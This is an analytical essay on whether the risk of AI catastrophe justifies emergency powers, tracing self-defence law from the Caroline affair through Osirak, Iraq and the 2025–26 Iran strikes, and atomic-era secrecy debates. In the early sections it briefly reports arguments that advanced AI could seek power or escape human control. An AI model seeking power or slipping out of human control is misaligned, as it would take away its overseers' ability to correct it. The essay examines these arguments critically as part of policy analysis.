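# When the Risk of Catastrophe Justifies Emergency Powers over AI Development

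## Emergency powers and the argument from future catastrophe

An emergency power is authority to act outside ordinary procedures or limits because of a claimed urgent danger. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) found emergency clauses in about 90 percent of the world's constitutions. The familiar grounds are war, insurrection and natural disaster. In the 2020s governments, companies and campaigners began to argue that artificial intelligence is another. Their case is unusual because the harm they fear most has not happened and might never happen. They speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. On that ground, people have proposed measures ranging from keeping research secret to bombing data centres.

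### How an emergency power differs from regulation

In 1954 the US Congress made it unlawful to make, own, use, import or export a nuclear facility without a licence (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Atomic Energy Licenses*, 2015). The rule is about as strict as peacetime law gets, but it is still ordinary regulation. Congress passed it before the country had a commercial nuclear power plant. It applies to everyone equally, and companies can read in advance what they have to do.

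On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a named item now needs an export licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the security concern, and the company had to cut off two new models for every customer. The department relied on a 2018 export statute, a use that the law firm Mayer Brown called novel in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

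The nuclear rule is more sweeping than the letter, but the letter is an emergency power because it had a single addressee, no published standard and no time to answer. It was binding without anyone declaring an emergency, which is why the definition above depends on what officials do rather than what they call it. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Energy Act* itself separates licensing from emergency authority, listing among its licensing rules a separate section on suspending licences "during war or national emergency".

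What counts as an emergency is less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) lists four aspects. An emergency is sudden, unforeseen and of unknown duration; it threatens life or well-being; somebody has to perceive it as an emergency (the US Constitution does not always settle who); and it calls for an immediate response. The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin thought emergencies were not stable or recurrent enough for officials to deal with them "according to rule". According to a footnote in the report, natural disasters no longer fit Corwin's description because standing programmes now handle them.

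That footnote is a problem for the case for emergency powers over AI. People have forecast an AI catastrophe for years, so it would not be unforeseen, and legislatures can write rules for what they foresee. Anyone who wants emergency powers has to explain why, despite the forecasts, there is not enough time to pass a statute.

Bjørnskov and Voigt list six practical questions to settle when granting an emergency power: what conditions trigger it, who declares it, who ends it, who checks that officials use it lawfully, who wields it, and what extra authority it confers. A sunset clause ends the power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Republican Rome had a version that ended the power after six months. In one survey of constitutions, the share that set a time limit and made any extension depend on the legislature rose from just under 19 percent in 1979 to about 36 percent in 2017.

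### Why AI raises the question

Most of the worry concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and their successors. One fear is misuse, since the models in the June letter could find previously unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. A model that helped design a pathogen would be more dangerous. Another fear is loss of control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the field does not know how to give advanced AI goals compatible with human survival. This fear is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Rivalry between states increases both risks, because a government that expects to lose a race has reason to skip precautions. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*,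 Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) extend this reasoning to the possibility that a state that sees a rival close to a transformative system might strike the rival's data centres first.

Governments can control compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, more easily than algorithms or trained models. Algorithms are ideas that researchers carry from job to job, and a trained model is a file that anyone can copy once it leaks. Compute comes mainly from advanced chips in data centres. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips, in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city, and only a handful of companies can design and make the best chips. A government can therefore count chips, license their sale and find the buildings from the air. This control weakens after training, because running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it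 did. It also weakens when a developer rents access abroad to chips that it could not have imported.

### The argument in five steps

Written out, the case for exceptional action goes like this:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would be irreversible, so nobody could learn from it and do better next time.
3. Clear warning may come too late to act on.
4. Ordinary procedure (legislation, rule-making, treaties, trials) is too slow for a danger of this kind.
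5. Therefore governments may take exceptional action now.

Each step has its own critics, and they would not all agree with one another.

One of the two central arguments for existential risk from AI holds that capable artificial agents will tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of that argument and calls for a case strong enough to match the policy interest that the fear has attracted. Even if the challenge succeeds completely, it doesn't address the risk of misuse, so it would narrow the first step of the argument for emergency powers without removing it.

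The second step, that the harm could not be undone, is true of extinction by definition but doubtful for many other harms. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, but nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once strangers have copies. A critic who expects mostly recoverable harms, such as a series of serious cyberattacks, rejects this step and will probably prefer liability rules and better ways of repairing damage to emergency powers.

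The dispute over the third step is about testing. Chinese authorities are extending their four-phase emergency framework (prevent, warn, respond, recover) to advanced AI, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes using frontier safety policies for the first two phases. Under such a policy, a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release and applies the safety measures it has planned for each level of danger. If the tests work, the warning comes early and the response is already planned. But it is far from certain that they will work, since tests can fail to detect a dangerous capability.

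Supporters of the fourth step can cite *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper which argues that action against catastrophic AI risk has been slow to develop and that existing rules deal piecemeal with matters such as privacy and consumer safety. However, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes laws on frontier models that California, New York and Illinois have already enacted. Legislatures can evidently act, but these laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A duty to report is much weaker than a power to stop a model, so the laws only partly support the critic's case.

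Lawyers and civil libertarians mostly object to the last step of the argument. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) fears that concern about AI will make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before an emergency occurs. The Civitas Institute, a Texas think tank, makes a narrower legal point about plans to have the president vet models before release. It argues that Congress did not write the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on military production, or related emergency provisions for that purpose. In *Locked Down*, the commentator Leicht accepts that the security risks are real but warns against placing frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees.

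A person could accept steps one to four and side with any of these three. Anthropic's own position comes close. The company wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statute with a transparent and fair process. The argument seems weakest in the inference from the first four steps to the conclusion. Those steps establish, at most, that something terrible may happen and that the usual procedures are too slow. They leave open which exceptional action would help, who should take it and for how long.

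### Securitization

Securitization, the political science term for how a public comes to accept the fifth step, means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed the idea, and *Security* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde 1998) sets it out at length. They treat security as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise does. A speaker names a thing to protect, declares that its survival is at stake and asks for measures beyond the usual rules. The attempt fails unless the audience accepts it.

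Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that the theory does not address whether the threat is real. A successful securitization shows that the portrayal of the threat persuaded people, but the portrayal may still be false. One of their examples is the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

The two researchers coded 25 American texts from government, technical bodies and the press, and found two ways of talking. Writers using threat language name an enemy and justify secrecy and unconstrained action. Those using risk language look for the conditions that could lead to harm, and call for safety margins and regulation. In a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarization made up 10.67 percent of the codings and regulation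 3.34 percent; the report mentioned China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up 1.60 percent and regulation 20.32 percent. A security commission can be expected to talk about adversaries, and these counts show how institutions talk, which is weaker evidence about what they would do.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a duty to report training runs and test results fits within normal politics, because aviation and pharmaceutical firms have similar duties. But they say a regime in which government registers, monitors and controls every system above a certain capability would probably need securitization first.

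### The tests from self-defence

Whether people *should* accept an exceptional measure is a separate question, and the law of self-defence has worked on it for a long time. Suppose a man in a car park swings a wheel wrench at a woman's head. She may hit him. Three conditions make that acceptable:

- Imminence is the requirement that the threatened harm be about to happen. If the man had only said on Monday that he would get her one day, she could go to the police, but she could not go to his house with a bat.
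- Necessity is the requirement that no less harmful means would avert the threat. If she can safely get into her car and lock the doors, many legal systems expect her to.
- Proportionality is the requirement that the harm she does not exceed what averting the threat warrants. She may not stab a man who is trying to knock her hat off.

In another version of the story, the man has locked her in a cellar and says he will kill her on Friday. On Tuesday he falls asleep with the key in reach. He is not about to attack her, yet most people would let her act, because she will not get another chance. Lawyers who apply this reasoning to states speak of the last window of opportunity, a reading of imminence that allows a state to act when waiting would remove its last chance to defend itself.

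The argument about AI depends heavily on that reading, since its third step is that by the time the danger is plainly imminent, it will be too late. But the cellar example involves a known attacker, a declared intention and a date, which the AI case usually lacks.

Between states, anticipatory self-defence means using force against an attack that is imminent but has not begun. Lawyers trace this standard to a quarrel over the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. Preventive force means using force against a threat that may form later. Much of the dispute over striking AI projects is about whether such a strike would be anticipatory or preventive.

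Proportionality is a less useful test when the possible harm is human extinction. Almost any measure looks proportionate to that harm unless the test also considers how likely extinction is and how much the measure would reduce that likelihood. Decisions about emergency powers therefore have to rely more on imminence and necessity.

### Four measures, from mildest to gravest

Secrecy is the mildest measure on the list, judged by direct harm alone. A laboratory withholds a result, or a government classifies it. A harsher form is prior restraint, a government order that stops speech or publication before it happens. The direct harm is slower science, which officials can usually undo by publishing later. But secrecy also hides the evidence that outsiders would need to judge the other measures.

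The next measure is control of compute, through licences for chips or limits on large data centres. This burdens many companies and countries that plan nothing dangerous.

Forcing a developer to disclose information or withdraw a model is more serious for the people affected. The government targets one developer, which may not see the evidence behind the order, and a withdrawal may take a product away from hundreds of millions of users.

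Sabotage and military force are in a different class. Cyberattacks or bombs destroy another party's property and may kill people, and no court can reverse the damage.

A justification for one of these measures does not carry over to the next, mainly because each must be necessary, and every milder measure is an alternative to the graver ones. Proving that chip licences would avert the danger, for example, also proves that bombing is unnecessary. An advocate of a graver measure therefore needs fresh evidence that the milder one has failed or would fail. The phrase "exceptional action" in step five makes this easy to miss, because it covers both a classified paper and an air raid.

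The facts in dispute also differ from one measure to the next. The case for secrecy depends on whether a result would help dangerous people, while the case for withdrawing a model depends on what that model can do and whether other models on the market can do the same. Before a strike, a government would have to know where the rival project is, how close it is to something catastrophic, and whether destroying the building would end the work or only move it into hiding.

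The legal authority also differs. A legislature can authorise the first three measures within its own borders, subject to its constitution, but its statute cannot create a right under international law to bomb another country. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the strike also risks causing a catastrophe, and that risk should be weighed against the one its planners hope to prevent.

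## Imminence in the law of self-defence, 1837 to 2026

### The *Caroline*

A government that wants to strike a foreign project without the UN Security Council's permission has to claim self-defence, because there are few other justifications in international law. Lawyers still judge such claims by the standard from the *Caroline* affair.

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Upper Canada held Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. American volunteers had joined them, and a small American steamer, the *Caroline*, ferried men and supplies to the island. On the night of December 29, a British party rowed out to destroy the steamer. They found it at Schlosser, on the New York bank, but boarded it anyway, drove off the crew, set it on fire and let the current carry it towards the falls. At least one American died.

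Britain pleaded self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that Britain would have to show a need to act that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Even then, he added, the raiders' actions could not be unreasonable or excessive. He repeated this standard to the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, in 1842. Ashburton accepted it but insisted that the raid had met it. The two governments never agreed on whether it had, and they let the matter drop.

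Webster's letter contains imminence ("instant"), necessity ("no choice of means") and proportionality (nothing excessive). But the case was an odd basis for a doctrine. Fighting around the island had already begun, so the British were interrupting a conflict rather than forestalling one. And in 1837 a state could lawfully go to war for almost any reason, so Webster was describing what one country might do to another while both still wanted peace. The formula is also very strict. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks, 2015) cites the political scientist Michael Doyle, who found virtually no use of force in history that satisfies it.

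### "If an armed attack occurs"

The UN Charter of 1945 ended states' general freedom to go to war. Under Article 2(4), member states may not threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The two explicit exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51, which preserves states' "inherent right" to defend themselves or an ally "if an armed attack occurs". A state acting in self-defence must report to the Council immediately and may continue only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

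Some lawyers take the five words about an armed attack literally and conclude that a state has no right to use force unless it has been attacked. Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup all read the article this way. They wanted a bright line, and they wanted states to bring threats to the Council before fighting began. Mary Ellen O'Connell of Notre Dame still defends a strict reading. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* (2025), she calls pre-emptive strikes unlawful unless the Council has authorised them.

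Their opponents rely on the word "inherent". Gill and Ducheine (2013), in *Anticipatory Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, point out that the drafters added Article 51 late, at the request of Latin American states that wanted to protect their mutual-assistance arrangements. Gill and Ducheine see no sign that anyone meant to change the older right. If that right already covered an imminent attack, as the Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals assumed when they cited the *Caroline*, it still does. The lawyer Thomas Franck, quoted by Leys (2020) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, appealed to common sense, arguing that no law should oblige a state to await "a first, perhaps decisive, military strike".

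The drafting history helps this side less than it might seem to, because the drafters could have left out the words about an armed attack but kept them. Franck's point is harder to answer, and even Brownlie conceded that a state may sometimes use force against an offensive operation before it strikes. According to Deeks, only a minority now think that a state must wait until it is struck, and only a minority think that preventive force is lawful. Most of the argument is about cases between these two positions.

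Deeks arranges these cases by how far off the attack is. She uses three terms, though two are mostly enough for this subject. Her middle category, "pre-emptive" self-defence, is the claim that a state may act in its last window of opportunity. Other writers use the same words differently, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

| | How far off is the attack? | Who will attack? | When? | Will it happen? |
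|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory self-defence | About to begin: the enemy is readying its missiles | Virtually certain | Virtually certain | Virtually certain |
| Last window of opportunity | Further off, but still near | An identified enemy with both the intent and the capacity | Within a short period | Good reasons to think it likely |
| Preventive force | Perhaps years, perhaps never | A suspected enemy | Unknown | Unknown |

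Suppose a country keeps nuclear weapons in a depot. On the last-window view, a neighbouring state may bomb the depot if it has concrete intelligence that the country is about to hand a weapon to terrorists, but not if it has only a general worry that this might happen some day.

Many scholars treat Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt's air force as the model of anticipatory self-defence. Egypt had massed its forces on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel met little criticism at the United Nations for the attack.

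### Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel said that Iraq meant to use it to make plutonium for bombs. It also said that it could not wait, because the reactor would start operating within months and bombing it after that would spread radioactive fallout over the city. This was a last-window argument, since on Israel's account the window for a strike was about to close, years before Iraq could have attacked anyone with a nuclear weapon.

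The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously rejected the claim in Resolution 487, which "strongly condemned" the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) quotes the American reasoning that there was no evidence Iraq had launched an attack or was planning one, and that a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". Later research also casts doubt on whether the raid worked. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued from Iraqi sources that it led Saddam Hussein to replace a slow programme under inspection with a larger, secret one.

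In September 2007 Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor at al Kibar in Syria, and hardly any government objected. Syria was still some way from producing material for a bomb, so the strike fell far short of Webster's standard. Deeks lists several differences between the Iraqi and Syrian cases that may explain the silence. Iraq had built in the open and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while Syria had built in secret with North Korean help. The CIA later published a briefing and a 12-minute video on the site, and IAEA inspectors found uranium particles there. Deeks doubts that these facts fully explain the difference and suggests that states may have become more tolerant of force where weapons of mass destruction are involved. She also warns that one case cannot prove this. Syria denied having a reactor, so it could not easily demand condemnation, and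 governments keep quiet for many reasons unrelated to law.

### The 2002 strategy and the war in Iraq

A year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration published a National Security Strategy that required much less certainty about an attack than the standards in the table. It said the United States might use force first "even if uncertainty remains" about when and where the enemy would attack. The administration argued that enemies with weapons of mass destruction could strike with little or no notice, when the victim would have few ways left to protect its people. It called this use of force pre-emption. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, classes it as preventive force and finds that almost no other state except Israel has supported it in practice.

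The public case for invading Iraq in March 2003 used the same reasoning. President Bush argued in an October 2002 speech that the United States could not wait for a "smoking gun that could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". Washington and London's formal legal case, however, rested mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions about Iraqi disarmament.

The evidence for such a threat was poor. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which the CIA took for centrifuge parts and specialists at the Department of Energy took for rocket casings. Papers about a uranium purchase in Niger were forgeries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Council two weeks before the invasion. The story of mobile biological laboratories came largely from one defector. After the war, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

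Officials had many motives, and some may simply have believed the intelligence. But a feared harm on this scale can make weak evidence look good enough. Suppose a government goes to war whenever p × H is greater than C, where p is the probability of the attack, H the number of people it would kill and C the number the war would kill. If we assume, generously, that the war would be sure to prevent the attack, p must exceed C/H to justify war. If the war would kill 100,000 people, the government needs to be more than 50 percent sure of an attack that would kill 200,000, but only more than 1 percent sure of one that would kill 10 million.

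A careful reader of the file on the tubes would not have thought an Iraqi nuclear attack more likely than not, but might well have put the chance above 1 percent. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney had chosen about that threshold in 2001, when he told officials that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, they should respond as though it were a certainty.

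No intelligence service can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance. At the lower figure, the war in this example would be expected to kill ten times as many people as it saved. The calculation also compares war only with doing nothing. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and were asking for more time, so a government that took necessity seriously would have had to explain why they should not have it. As the feared harm grows, the threshold C/H falls towards zero, and any evidence at all will meet it.

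### The High-level Panel's answer

In 2004 a High-level Panel appointed by Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, accepted anticipatory self-defence. It said a threatened state may act alone when an attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. A state that fears a more distant threat should take its arguments and evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force if persuaded. The panel opposed letting states make that decision for themselves because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

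This answer is attractive because it makes the frightened party show its evidence to someone else. It also avoids the objection that the law leaves states helpless against distant dangers, since the Council can act against a "threat to the peace" long before anyone attacks. Its weakness is that any of five countries can veto a resolution, including one about its own conduct. A government that believes in a grave danger won't readily accept that Russia, China or the United States may forbid it to respond.

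### Bethlehem's factors

Other lawyers tried to loosen imminence without abandoning it. Daniel Bethlehem, until 2011 the chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2012. They dealt with self-defence against armed groups such as al-Qaeda. On his approach, whether an attack is imminent depends on all the circumstances, including five factors:

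- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the expected attack belongs to a concerted pattern of continuing armed activity;
- the likely scale of the attack, and the injury, loss or damage it would cause if nobody acted;
- the likelihood of other opportunities to act effectively in self-defence with less harm to bystanders.

A state need not know where an attack will come or exactly what form it will take if it has a reasonable and objective basis for thinking that the attack is imminent.

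Only the first factor has much to do with time. O'Meara calls this kind of test "contextual imminence" and concludes that it restates the necessity requirement. He doubts that it is yet customary law, meaning law that binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as binding. He worries less than most about what the test could permit, because he reads it as still requiring that force be the only reasonable choice at the time against a positively identified future attack. On that reading, a latent threat never qualifies, however grave.

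Others think the test is too permissive. O'Connell's "Dangerous Departures" criticised the principles in 2013. When Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, set out a similar view in 2016, the Harvard lawyer Jack Goldsmith called it virtually equivalent to the Bush administration's doctrine. Bethlehem insisted that there was a big difference, according to Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine*. The wording of his principles supports him, since they require a reasonable and objective basis for believing that an attack is imminent. But he didn't say how much weight each factor should carry. A government that fears a very large attack can therefore give great weight to the fourth factor, the attack's likely scale, and little to the second, its probability, as the case for war in Iraq did.

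The principles also suit armed groups better than states. As Deeks notes, many terrorist groups exist only to carry out attacks, so there is little doubt about their intentions once they have the means. A state may build a weapon for deterrence or prestige and never use it.

### The strikes on Iran, 2025 and 2026

On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and military leadership, and the United States joined later that month. Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, called the operation a "preventative strike", according to *Are Israel's actions in Iran illegal?* (2025). Most lawyers think preventive force is unlawful. Israel's June 17 letter to the Security Council and the American letter of June 27 relied instead on anticipatory and collective self-defence, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025).

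D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, understands both governments to have made a last-window argument in 2025, namely that Iran was enriching uranium, had declared for decades that Israel should not exist, and might soon be impossible to stop. *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, accepts that Israel was responding lawfully to an imminent attack. Another Lieber Institute article, *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), denies that the strikes qualified as self-defence. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer quoted by Middle East Eye, judged the strikes "almost certainly illegal".

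Israel had a second argument, which did not depend on imminence. It was that the two countries were already at war, because Iran had fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024 and over 180 missiles that October. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, published a defence of this kind, arguing that once a conflict is under way, a state does not have to show that an attack is imminent before each new strike. The Israeli scholars Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, writing for Just Security, found the claim of a continuing conflict reasonable, but added that the latest attacks still had to be necessary and proportionate.

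Governments were less clearly divided than lawyers. At the Security Council, several members declared the attack illegal, while others called only for de-escalation and a return to talks, according to Just Security. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc that includes China, Russia and Iran, condemned a "gross violation" of the Charter in a statement that Völkerrechtsblog reproduces. Prothom Alo's *Debate rages over legality of Israel's attack on Iran* (2025) reports that legal experts were worried by what looked like other states' implicit support for Israel's idea of self-defence.

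The bombing also matters for necessity because outsiders lost track of enriched uranium whose location they had known before June. The bombing ended inspectors' access to the damaged sites, and by September the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer account for about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, as Opinio Juris reports.

The second war began on February 28, 2026, with almost nine hundred strikes in twelve hours. They killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the military command. This time the American explanations kept changing. President Trump had warned that Iranian missiles could soon reach the United States, but his own Director of National Intelligence told Congress in March that Iran could *begin* to develop such a missile before 2035 if it tried. *Trump's War Against Iran Violates International Law* (Dorf on Law, 2026) compares the official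 claims with those of 2003. It rejects the claim that Iran was days away from having enough material for a bomb, and argues that the war would have been unlawful even if the claim had been true.

On March 2, Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the threat was imminent because Israel was going to attack Iran and Iran would then hit American forces, so the United States had to move first. In *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*, a reply published by Just Security, Eliav Lieblich notes that this argument doubles the usual uncertainty because it depends on predicting two governments instead of one. He also objects that the United States had planned the opening attack with Israel for months, and that no state can plead fear of retaliation for an attack it is helping to carry out. If Washington was worried about its bases, he argues, it could have used its influence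 to stop Israel.

By April the administration had dropped its claim of imminence, and the State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), by its legal adviser Reed Rubinstein, stated that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". Rubinstein argued that the bombing was part of an armed conflict that had gone on since at least June 2025, so no fresh test applied. But he kept part of the imminence argument in a footnote, where he maintained that the last effective opportunity to defend a population against an Iranian nuclear attack would come "before it obtains a nuclear weapon and the ability to attack with it". He cited Bethlehem's article when listing the factors that should count towards imminence, though that article was about armed groups, not states.

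The reply in Just Security is persuasive on the main point. Lawyers ask whether an armed conflict exists to decide whether the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners and civilians, and the capture of a single soldier can be enough to start one. That threshold is far too low for deciding who may start bombing. Russia was already in a conflict with Ukraine in February 2022, and that did not make its invasion lawful. Trump had also publicly declared the 2025 war over. Rubinstein's main authority was Egan's 2016 speech, but Egan was speaking about armed groups and said only that a state need not reassess *imminence* before each action. He did not exempt the state from necessity and proportionality. The American case looked especially weak on necessity, since the Omani mediators had expected technical talks with Iran to continue the following week.

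*Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defended the operations, but they had fewer scholarly defenders than the year before. More than 100 international lawyers signed an open letter, reprinted in Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn*, that found no evidence of an imminent threat. Joe Kent, who ran the US National Counterterrorism Center, resigned on March 17 and said the same, according to the Mail & Guardian. Shany and Cohen, who had been fairly sympathetic in 2025, thought the new war was harder to justify because the earlier strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme. In a piece for Just Security, they called the American case "even more tenuous" than the Israeli one. They also suggested that the law might have to change to deal with such threats. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* replied directly to them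 and called the strikes aggression.

D'Alessandra reports that many American allies at first refused to let the United States launch attacks from bases on their territory. Canada's prime minister, who had expressed some sympathy for the operation's aims, called it inconsistent with international law. Other Western governments responded mildly or even supported it. On March 11, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution demanded that Iran stop attacking Jordan and six Gulf states, and did not mention the strikes of February 28. Khachatryan (2026), in *The Best Available Self-Defense*, attributes the omission to the veto and denies that it amounts to a finding that the strikes were lawful. That is surely right, but it weakens the High-level Panel's proposal that the Council judge claims of distant danger, because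 the United States, which was bombing Iran, could veto the Council's judgment.

The State Department's retreat suggests that imminence still constrains governments. If it didn't, the department's lawyers could have just claimed that an attack was imminent. They chose a strained theory about a continuing war instead, presumably because people would have asked for evidence of an imminent attack.

### Why insist on imminence?

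Imminence is a proxy for necessity, and few defenders of the rule think timing matters for its own sake. While an attack is still far off, a government has time for inspections, sanctions, warnings, better defences and talks. As long as any of these might work, it does not need to use force.

Waiting also improves the evidence. Deeks quotes Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia, who argues that delay tends to reveal an adversary's intentions. An army preparing to invade has to move fuel, ammunition and field hospitals, which satellites can photograph. A government that strikes five years earlier has to guess at decisions its enemy has not yet made.

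Without an imminence requirement, states could also find pretexts for force more easily. Almost any government can sincerely say that a hostile neighbour is a grave long-term danger, but a claim that the neighbour was about to attack is much easier to check. O'Meara fears that a right to act against unspecified future threats would mostly benefit militarily powerful states, which could use force very widely while claiming to obey the law. Such a right would also make other states more nervous. If each of two rivals may strike on suspicion, each has a reason to strike first, which makes their suspicions more reasonable.

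The opposing argument is that the last window of opportunity to prevent an attack may close long before the attack comes. The lawyer Christopher Greenwood has argued that a threat from weapons of mass destruction can be imminent when a conventional threat at the same stage would not be, because a state cannot effectively protect its population once the weapons are on their way. Terrorists hide their preparations, and a cyberattack may arrive so fast that a state which waits for Webster's "no moment for deliberation" will suffer the attack. Waiting also does not always improve the evidence, since a country building a bomb in secret may become harder to watch if it moves the work underground.

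These are good objections to a rule based purely on time. They show that a defender may have to act early if an attack is coming, but whether one is coming needs separate evidence. Supporters of the last-window reading sometimes write as though the closing window were itself evidence of danger. Deeks's version avoids this mistake because it requires the enemy to have both the intent and the capacity to attack already. In his footnote, Rubinstein drops the capacity requirement, since the window he describes closes before Iran has the weapon. He infers intent largely from decades of speeches and support for armed groups.

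If a government may infer another country's intent and forecast its capacity, the last window argument justifies attacking any country that is about to acquire a serious weapon. By that reasoning, the United States could have justified attacking the Soviet Union before its first nuclear test in 1949, as some Americans urged, and the Soviet Union could have justified attacking China before its first test in 1964. Both tests went ahead, and neither country went on to use a nuclear weapon in war. That record is short and owes something to luck, but a government that acted on the argument in those years would have started a war to prevent an attack that did not happen.

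A defensible exception would therefore relax only the requirement about time. The government would still need specific evidence of who intends to attack and with what, a reason to think the chance to stop them is about to disappear, and an account of the milder measures that had failed. The man in the cellar who has named Friday meets that standard. Iraq in 2003 did not, and on the public evidence neither did Iran in 2026. An unintended danger, such as a rival losing control of its AI, would not meet it either, because there is no attacker.

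## Atomic secrecy and calls for preventive war, 1939 to 1979

The atomic bomb was the first technology that many well-informed people thought could end civilisation. Between 1939 and 1979, scientists, officials and judges debated most of what people now debate about AI, from voluntary secrecy to preventive war against a rival.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron hitting an atom released two neutrons, and each of those released two more, the energy would multiply quickly. He did not know which element would behave this way, but he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart's *Scientists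 with a secret* quotes his prediction that many people would find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". That prediction is the third step of the argument for emergency powers, and Szilard wrote it more than three years before the discovery of uranium fission. His British colleagues thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

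News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. "Nuts!" said Fermi, who thought a chain reaction unlikely. Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative. Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. They couldn't settle the disagreement with evidence because nobody had yet measured whether fission released spare neutrons.

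By mid-March 1939 the Columbia group had measured about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. That week German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi disliked secrecy on principle, but he gave way to the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Szilard's friends then cabled a plan to Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit, but the journals would delay printing them and the manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret, but went along.

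Joliot refused to withhold his results. He believed in open science, he expected somebody else to publish if he didn't, and he needed credit for discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power. He also thought Americans had already announced the key result. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the bomb project, apparently traces the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart traces it to a news agency's report, which confused the neutrons that matter with a harmless kind that uranium emits seconds later. In April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5. Physicists in Britain and Germany read the paper and wrote to their governments, which then began to support research.

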